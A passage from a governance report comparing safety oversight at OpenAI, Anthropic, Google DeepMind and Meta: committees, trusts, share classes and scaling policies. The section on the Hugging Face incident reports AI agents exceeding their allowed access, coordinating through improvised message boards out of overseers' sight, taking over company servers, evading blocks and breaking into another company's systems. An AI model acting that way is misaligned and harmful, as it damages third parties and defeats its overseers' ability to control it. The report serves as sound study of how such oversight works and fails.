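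| The power to halt a release | The Foundation board's 2024 consent and the agreements with the states | The committee, backed by the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors; the attorneys general |
| The chair's observer seat | The agreements with the states | The attorneys general; the Foundation, by removing directors who shut him out |

Only the attorneys general and the Foundation are likely to enforce these commitments. People harmed by a model are not parties to either agreement. Shareholders could in principle sue if the company ignored its certificate of incorporation, but few would pay for a lawsuit that would make the company earn less.

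The attorneys general can act only on what they know. The memorandum requires senior company managers to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year, but it has no such requirement for the SSC. The Foundation must notify Bonta before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but it does not need his consent.

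The Foundation can act faster, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation keeps them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. It would have to tell Bonta at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy specialists at two advocacy groups. He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying the model. He testified that the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who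 covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

Kolter did not identify the models in the testimony reported in these sources. The sources also contain no information about how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, or whether OpenAI changed anything before it released the models. His testimony would fit either a two-day delay for a missing document or a two-month delay for a new safeguard.

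Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. He gave it under oath, in a trial where Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's account of its safety work. But he was describing his own committee, and a chair who had never delayed anything would have looked ineffective. He was probably truthful about the number of requests, because it could be checked against OpenAI's records, but his claim that there was no pushback is harder to check.

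It is also harder to interpret, because executives may have accepted the committee's right to decide, or the committee may have asked only for delays that executives could easily accept. The reported testimony includes no case of the committee refusing a launch that the chief executive badly wanted, which would be the real test of its power to halt one. Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, although the agreements allow it to require them. That word alone doesn't show that the committee is weak, since a chair who expects people to cooperate will normally ask first.

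The informal delays may be more important than the formal ones. They suggest that a release normally waits for the committee's final review, so the committee can delay a launch without claiming that the model is unsafe. It only has to ask a question that the executives can't yet answer, and they can end the delay by supplying the data. The power to demand information is the mildest a board has, but by Kolter's account it has delayed releases more often than the power to halt them.

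The number of delays is a poor measure of the committee's influence. If executives expect the committee to ask for a certain test, they will run it beforehand and nobody will record a delay. A committee that asks for nothing would also have no recorded delays. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to see what the executives prepared for the committee and whether it changed over time.

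### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

On the day Kolter testified, an OpenAI agent left a message for other agents on an internal server meant only to supply them with software. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the Hugging Face incident to this period. Later agents found the messages and replied, turning the server into an improvised message board.

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems because they expected to find material there that would help them with the test. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain's summary of the published findings.

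| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving messages for one another | Nobody that day, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An internal team, at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the cyber test | The responders; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
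| 5 to 7 July | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests | Leaders of incident response, who do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own tests with the break-in | OpenAI's responders, who then report regularly to the executives |
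| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | The committee, which OpenAI says is overseeing the review |

An internal team had therefore seen agents get past the restrictions more than six weeks before the break-in began, and the on-call staff made their decision two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism and wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

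The 27 June decision probably looked more reasonable at the time, because staff had told the agents to hack and the alert was about apparent hacking. Stopping the test would also have interrupted safety work. The decision to resume the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had found that agents had taken over part of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI blocked the route it knew about, but the agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart.

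It is much less clear what the executives knew. OpenAI's report describes what "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" failed to understand on 5 and 6 July, but these leaders might work several levels below Altman. Its table of key events runs from 20 April to 20 July and includes no briefing of executives or directors. The first reports to executives that OpenAI describes came after responders had worked out the scope of the agents' activity, which suggests that executives received them on 20 July or shortly afterwards. Some executives may have heard of the outage in early July without hearing what caused it.

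### What the committee knew and did

The first public sign that the committee knew of the incident came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems. A week later, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's executives.

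Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents when Сизов's report was published in September, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view. According to the technical report, the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance. The technical report describes the committee's general role but mentions no question the committee asked or measure it required.

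The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or, if so, how it responded. The remedy depends on the answer. If the committee was not told, the reporting channels failed, and more cautious directors would have done no better. If it was told in June and let the tests continue, the directors misjudged the risk.

A final review before release could not have caught this problem, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI built for internal use. But the committee could have set a rule in advance that would have applied on 26 May, for example that OpenAI must stop any test in which an agent gets out of its environment and tell the committee within a day.

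OpenAI has since begun to write such rules for its staff. It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report to their superiors, which teams must respond, and who may pause the work or approve restarting it. The plan's four steps, as set out in the technical report, mention safety, security and alignment teams but not the directors, so the committee may still depend on an executive to judge which incidents it needs to hear about.

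The outside investigation can't fill this gap. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published 91 pages on how the agents had worked together. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in, but it starts after the warnings of May and June and ends before OpenAI discovered what had happened. The investigators could therefore explain little about what managers or directors had known.

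The narrow scope was practical because a short investigation could produce results within weeks, but it left OpenAI to give its own account of the most embarrassing matters. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused the investigators any information. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office pointed out that METR still considered it an open question "whether this was part of a broader pattern", and complained that the company's earlier response had left many of the congressman's questions unanswered.

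### Overlapping boards, part-time members and secret terms

The September 2026 report that quotes Kolter's testimony is also the most detailed criticism of the committee. Its five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, and they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They are advocates, but they rate OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

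Their strongest criticism is that the two boards overlapped. When they wrote, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, so three of the four committee members were supervising a company they also helped to run. The Foundation's most powerful remedy is to remove the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors would have had to vote on removing themselves or their closest colleagues.

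Serving on both boards lets directors hear about the company's plans early, and on either board they must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. On paper, this leaves them with no conflict over safety. But they also approve budgets and sales targets at other meetings, where they may consider profit, and are likely to have committed to a launch before they review its safety. OpenAI agreed to give directors with two seats annual training on their duties, but the training does not change what they have already approved.

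Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. According to Not For Private Gain, most directors have business ties to OpenAI or hold interests in the industry. OpenAI promised that a majority of the company's directors would be independent, but the company's board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgement. The worry is that a director whose company depends on OpenAI will avoid a fight with its chief executive, even though a customer may well want an unsafe product delayed.

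The members of the committee also work part time, and the critics found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps them with oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and the Foundation still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

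A small staff of its own would help the committee, though OpenAI can reply that the committee already has plenty of experts to call on. Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety, and four directors could not reproduce their work even with a staff of 20. But those 200 people report to the executives. The committee's own staff could read incident reports between meetings and notice what a summary had left out. Someone doing that job might have asked in June why a test had set off a security alert.

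The Foundation seems able to get such a staff if it wants one. The memorandum obliges the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the directors may never have asked for one, since the executives could not lawfully have refused a reasonable request. But people lent by the company might expect to return to it, which is a good reason to hire some from outside.

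The lack of public evidence is weak evidence here, because OpenAI publishes so little about the committee. When the critics wrote, the company had not released the contract on the approval right, the agreement on staff and resources, or the 2024 consent, though California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the approval contract. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a committee that discusses security flaws can't publish its minutes. But OpenAI would not reveal any flaws by publishing a definition of "safety and security" or stating whether launches need the committee's consent.

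The critics go too far in rating the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty, a rating they base mainly on the Hugging Face incident and other failures. The duty governs what directors consider, and an accident doesn't show that any director considered the shareholders' profits. Employees made the known decisions about the tests, and they may have misread the danger without considering money. To show a breach, someone would have to know what the directors discussed.

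### Christiano's appointment and the mission report

OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the AI industry is not on track to control its most serious risks. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

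Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

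Christiano's appointment answers some of the criticism. The committee now has two members who don't sit on the company's board, and both can judge a technical argument without relying on an executive to explain it. If its other members have stayed, though, three of the five still sit on both boards and can outvote them. Christiano also can't make up for the missing staff by himself. He wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment" and called the committee's role in overseeing risk important and challenging.

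The company must also report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The critics had found no such report by early September 2026, with the first due within about two months. They want the report to explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in, when it has delayed a model, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum requires none of this, so the company could comply with a report that never mentions the committee. The executives the committee oversees would probably have a large part in writing it. Kolter and Christiano could publish their own account of the two formal delays, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

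## Anthropic's trust, board and founders

Anthropic lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of its directors. The trustees are outsiders who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. They cannot block a model release themselves, whereas OpenAI gave a committee of directors the power to halt one.

The best source on the powers of Anthropic's trustees, directors and executives is the registration statement the company filed on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is good evidence of the rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how these people use their powers.

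### Seven directors and five classes of shares

Anthropic calls its governance "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company has five classes of shares, three of which exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other directors | No |
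| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The general vote decides the other three seats. Even if every Class A shareholder opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would win by 50.1 to 49.9.

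Founder LLC has seven members, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Each member has one vote, so any four control the Class F share, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so a disagreement among the founders could give ordinary shareholders the deciding vote.

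The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. Shareholders would then need several years to replace the board.

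*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board shortly before the listing. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom an investor class had elected.

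The trust reportedly nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill the seat. This condition is less certain than the rest of the structure because Anthropic does not mention it on the cover of its filing, where it writes only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. The condition would matter a lot, because without the seventh director the trust would have elected only three of six directors, which is not a majority.

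Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that another party controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board.

### What changed before the share sale

Anthropic released seven drafts of the registration statement, and the earliest left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft gave the founders their 50.1 per cent share, with no end date.

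An amendment to the public filing on 2 November kept both the founders' 50.1 per cent and the trust's right to elect a majority of the board, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each, but sold about 980 million for $83 each. Trading began on 19 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion.

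The founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly an eighth of the company. Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would not reduce the Class F vote. That vote protects them from investors who want faster launches and equally from anyone who thinks they are launching too fast.

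### A dispute over a launch

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in two weeks. The trustees think it is unsafe, while Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees can object to the launch only if they know about it. Under the charter that loops describes, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. His examples don't include an ordinary launch. The trustees would more likely hear of one through their role advising executives on major decisions about AI's risks, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

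The trustees can tell Amodei that he is wrong, but he doesn't have to act on it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) reports that the IPO filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

The trustees could then turn to the directors they elected. Four directors are a majority of the seven and could order a delay, but the trustees can't tell them how to vote. Directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company and its stated purpose, whoever elected them, and those who had seen the test results might honestly side with Amodei.

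If the trust's directors disagreed with the trustees, the trustees could replace them. For example, if all seven seats were full and two of the trust's four directors wanted to delay a launch, the other two could vote with the three directors whom the founders elected and approve it five to two. To block the launch four to three, the trustees would have to replace both of the trust's directors who supported it. If one of those seats needs the nominating committee's consent, the committee could refuse the new candidate and leave the board split three to three. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei would win if that rule survived the listing.

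The removal might take only a day, because the trust is the only holder of its class of stock and may be able to act by signing a document. Finding replacements takes much longer. Kreps's seat was still empty five months after he left, although the trustees might move faster in an emergency. New directors would then have to inform themselves before overruling the executives. The model would probably be on sale by then, so the trust's power over directors is more useful for changing a policy or stopping a later model.

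A new majority could also dismiss Amodei, though he might remain a director because the founders' company would still elect three members of the board. The directors would also have to consider whether the staff would work for someone else, since staff threats to quit led OpenAI's board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic considers the trust an experiment, and a failsafe would help if trustees proved incompetent or drifted from the mission.

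The failsafe could also remove trustees who were doing their job. Before the filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders did not know the terms and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and called this the one key difference from OpenAI's structure.

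Since then, the founders have gained half of the general vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the registration statement, Zvi Mowshowitz claims that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The cover of the filing is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. The founders can't vote out the trust's directors, because only the trust can elect or remove them. They also can't easily amend the charter. Under Delaware law, the board must normally propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors could refuse. A class of shares also generally gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let shareholders convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed.

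That leaves a failsafe outside the charter, probably in the trust agreement, which loops could not examine because Anthropic had not published it. The founders could not meet a high threshold alone. Their Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and their Class A shares bring their total to at least 56 per cent. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, they would need about another tenth of the vote from others.

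Employees could supply it through Class A shares, which many of them own, or through Class E shares, which all employees except the co-founders are to receive. Anthropic's cover page limits the Class E vote to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If the trust is one of the protected matters, ending it may require the approval of both the founders and the employees, which would fit Mowshowitz's claim.

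That check would have some value at a company that recruits people who worry about AI. However, employees also own valuable shares, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. They had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, employees and founders who wanted the same result might be able to get it under the company's rules.

The filing also allows for the trust's share to disappear or pass to somebody who is not bound by the mission. Reuters reported that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. Those provisions would preserve the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, but not an independent body that could replace directors who did this badly.

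### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, and neither is a company executive.

The Reuters report that names the committee's members does not mention any power to stop a release. Under Delaware law, a committee of directors has the powers that the board delegates to it, so this one might only read reports, or every launch might require its consent. It may not have the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which two state attorneys general can help to enforce. If it is only advisory, its members would need two more votes to get the board to delay a launch.

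The committee is also small, and its members' expertise is in other fields. Narasimhan has worked in medicine for more than two decades and knows how regulators test products that could kill people. Liddell helped take General Motors public and served in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). They can ask executives good questions about procedure, but they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability. Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, which leaves him little time to examine the tests himself.

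### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's directors approve changes to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a power that OpenAI's directors seem to lack. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

The board and the trust had less say over individual models. The same two executives decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the directors and trustees before doing so. This gave the directors a chance to intervene, but the executives did not need their consent.

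That policy had promised that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The trust can request an outside review of the Risk Reports, according to *The Filing*, a post on thesythesis.ai, though a blog post is weak evidence for a rule of this kind.

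Anthropic gave two reasons, both about competition with less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals continued. The company also argued that a single lab could not meet the policy's strictest requirements without cooperation from the rest of the industry.

Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worrying. He warned that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses".

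Under the old promise, directors could ask whether the safeguards were adequate, but the new rule means they must also ask how far ahead Anthropic is. A company rarely knows what its rivals have not yet released, so an executive who wants to continue can say that a competitor is close behind, and the directors will find this hard to disprove.

Withdrawing the promise openly was arguably more honest than breaking it, and a defender could add that a promise Anthropic did not expect to keep was worth little. But people make promises in advance because they expect keeping them to be hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anyone outside the company saw it stop a model.

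If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved version 3.0 and consulted the trustees. No director or trustee is known to have dissented, and the company has not published the trustees' advice.

The trust did not yet have a majority on the board in late February. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has checked the trust's record, Anthropic announced in April that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust its majority. The board therefore seems to have had six members in late February, three of them chosen by the trust. One of those three, Liddell, had joined 11 days before the new policy took effect. Even if all three had voted against the policy, they could only have tied the vote, and Amodei could have broken the tie if the tie-breaking rule already existed.

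The trustees could still have objected publicly, or told their directors they would not re-elect anyone who supported the change. Their silence may mean they agreed with Kaplan, or that they were unwilling to fight the founders over a policy when no particular model was in dispute.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Anthropic wants trustees who are free to disagree with it, so the trust's arrangements are meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that this structure gives its directors an incentive to weigh the public's interests at "key junctures" with effects far beyond the company. Shareholders might remove a director for giving up revenue for safety, whereas the trust might remove one for caring too little about safety, provided that the trustees care about it themselves.

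The trust had four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have experience with large institutions and public risks, but none became known for work on AI safety, one of the fields Anthropic says the trust should cover.

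The trustees also choose their own successors. This protects the trust from executives who want to appoint their friends, but nobody outside the trust can correct trustees who have stopped asking hard questions.

The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. There's no evidence that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a well-paid post at the company has a reason not to annoy its founders, even if he owns none of its shares. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that risk.

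### What safety could cost shareholders

Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lose them money. In the filing, it describes decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public benefit.

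These warnings help a director who wants to delay a model, because shareholders who bought after reading them will find it harder to claim that the delay deceived them. But Anthropic tells investors only that it may put safety first, so the same filing would be accurate if the company never delayed a model.

Anthropic also warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes it harder to remove directors or buy the company against its leaders' wishes, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. This means investors can't force the board to speed up, or to slow down if they think Anthropic is being reckless.

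Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees, who are partly paid in shares, and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its executives need models to sell.

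In the short run, however, Anthropic can afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Its third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, so even a month without sales would have cost it less than 5 per cent of its cash and investments. Holding back one model while customers kept using the others would cost much less. These figures would have made it hard for an Anthropic executive to argue in 2026 that the company could not survive a month's delay.

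On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to satisfy itself that its systems were safe and that people could still control them. He said neither commercial nor political pressure would sway the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stricter than version 3.0, which makes a pause depend partly on Anthropic's lead, but the promise is his own, and neither the directors nor the trustees have to hold him to it. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic did not intend to slow frontier development alone and wanted most of the steps to apply to the whole industry.

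The sharpest disagreement over the structure is whether it would hold in a crisis. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, clients and investors asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he said it could not. Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors did not have to do, so they have less freedom to let the company collapse for the sake of the mission. But a majority of them can still dismiss the chief executive in a single vote. If Israel was right, it is because the directors would be unlikely to try, which would not reassure someone who wants the board to be able to dismiss the chief executive.

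Academic opinion is mixed. Before the public filing, Fortune discussed a paper that rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's but concluded that Anthropic's design had not resolved the conflict between mission and money. In November, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Frazier discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it clashes with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). One answer is to make the commitment hard to amend. The trust does this better than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because changing the trust apparently takes a supermajority, while the board could drop the policy's promise to pause with an ordinary vote.

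### No dispute on record

There is no public record of a safety dispute on Anthropic's board. Kreps's resignation is the closest thing to an unexplained departure, and loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back, but there is no sign that a director or trustee had to insist on it.

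Anthropic's directors may be publicly silent because they agree with the executives. The company's founders left OpenAI together, and the trustees may look for directors who share the founders' views. But the public would see the same silence if directors had objected and lost. Before November 2023, outsiders knew almost nothing about the distrust on OpenAI's board, and most of what they know now came out because Musk sued. Nobody has yet questioned Anthropic's directors under oath about a release. As at OpenAI, executives may also change a plan before the directors have to object.

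As a listed American company, Anthropic must disclose within four business days any disagreement about its operations, policies or practices that leads a director to resign, if an executive officer knows of it. Directors can therefore threaten to force a disclosure by resigning, which they could not do when the company was private. The rule does not cover trustees, or directors who lose an argument but stay on the board.

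## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where a parent or founder has control

A director of Alphabet or Meta who resigned over an unsafe model could force the same kind of disclosure, because both companies are listed in America. A director who stayed could do much less than one at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust can replace directors without the chief executive's agreement. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the controlling owners ultimately hold that power, and at Meta and xAI the controlling owner is also the chief executive.

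### Google DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. According to press reports at the time, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that an unpublished agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google did not publish a list of members, and later press accounts describe only one meeting, in 2015.

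DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told staff that the talks were over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work.

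DeepMind had little bargaining power after its sale to Google. It needed its parent company's money, and its 2019 accounts show that the parent waived a £1.1 billion debt. Google had promised an ethics board, but the founders were probably the only people who could have enforced that promise, and they now worked for Google.

Google DeepMind now has two internal councils, according to its own publications. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, while the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks. In February 2025 the company's safety framework listed both among the bodies that could approve its response to a model with dangerous capabilities. Both are company committees, so they have no authority over the executives above them.

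Suppose the AGI Safety Council wanted to hold back a new Gemini model and Google's product managers wanted to launch it. Hassabis could side with the council, but he answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, who could overrule him. Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholders' votes, so they can replace the directors if they vote together.

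Alphabet's independent directors can ask questions at the third of these steps, but the public has little information on which models they hear about. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to the written duties of the board's audit committee. Alphabet opposed the proposal, saying its directors already oversaw AI. In 2025 the company agreed to set up a board committee on risk and compliance, but this was part of settling a shareholder lawsuit about competition law.

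An acquired company's terms can do little to bind its owner. When Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a commitment that nobody would use its technology for military purposes, according to a 2024 report in TIME. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, so this does not show that Google overruled him, but he would have had no independent body to appeal to if he had objected.

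### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg can make some of Meta's most important decisions without a shareholders' meeting. On 20 October 2026, companies that hold his shares approved a new corporate charter by written consent, and Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) notified the other shareholders afterwards. The companies owned about 316 million Class B shares, which have ten votes each, compared with one for a Class A share. This gave them 56.1 per cent of the votes with roughly an eighth of Meta's stock.

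Meta's new charter, which takes effect in January 2027, creates non-voting Class C shares. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they already own. Meta can then use Class C shares to raise money and pay employees without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the vote.

If most of Meta's directors thought a model was unsafe, they could order a delay, and the executives would have to obey. But Zuckerberg could probably use his votes to replace those directors by written consent, and the new ones could lift the delay the same day. If the old directors had dismissed him first, their successors could rehire him. Sam Altman had no such votes in 2023 and needed the support of OpenAI's staff and Microsoft to get his job back. A Meta director can stop a launch only by persuading Zuckerberg or by making a public fight embarrassing enough that he prefers to wait.

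The law restrains a controlling shareholder in some cases. Courts look closely at deals in which the controller's interests differ from those of other shareholders, so companies use special committees of independent directors to review them. When Facebook, as Meta was then called, tried to create non-voting shares in 2016, its special committee unanimously recommended the change. Shareholders sued, alleging that Marc Andreessen, a member of the committee, had secretly coached Zuckerberg during the negotiations. The company dropped the plan in 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

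A risky launch is different because Zuckerberg and the other shareholders would all hope to profit from it. The people it endangers might own no shares, so this protection would not help them.

Meta's directors also have the usual duty to set up a reporting system and act on serious warnings. In July 2025, on the second day of the trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a lawsuit that accused them of failing to make the company keep a privacy agreement with the government. Most of them had not yet had to testify. Such a suit gives directors a reason to record warnings about AI in the minutes, but it comes years after the decision it challenges.

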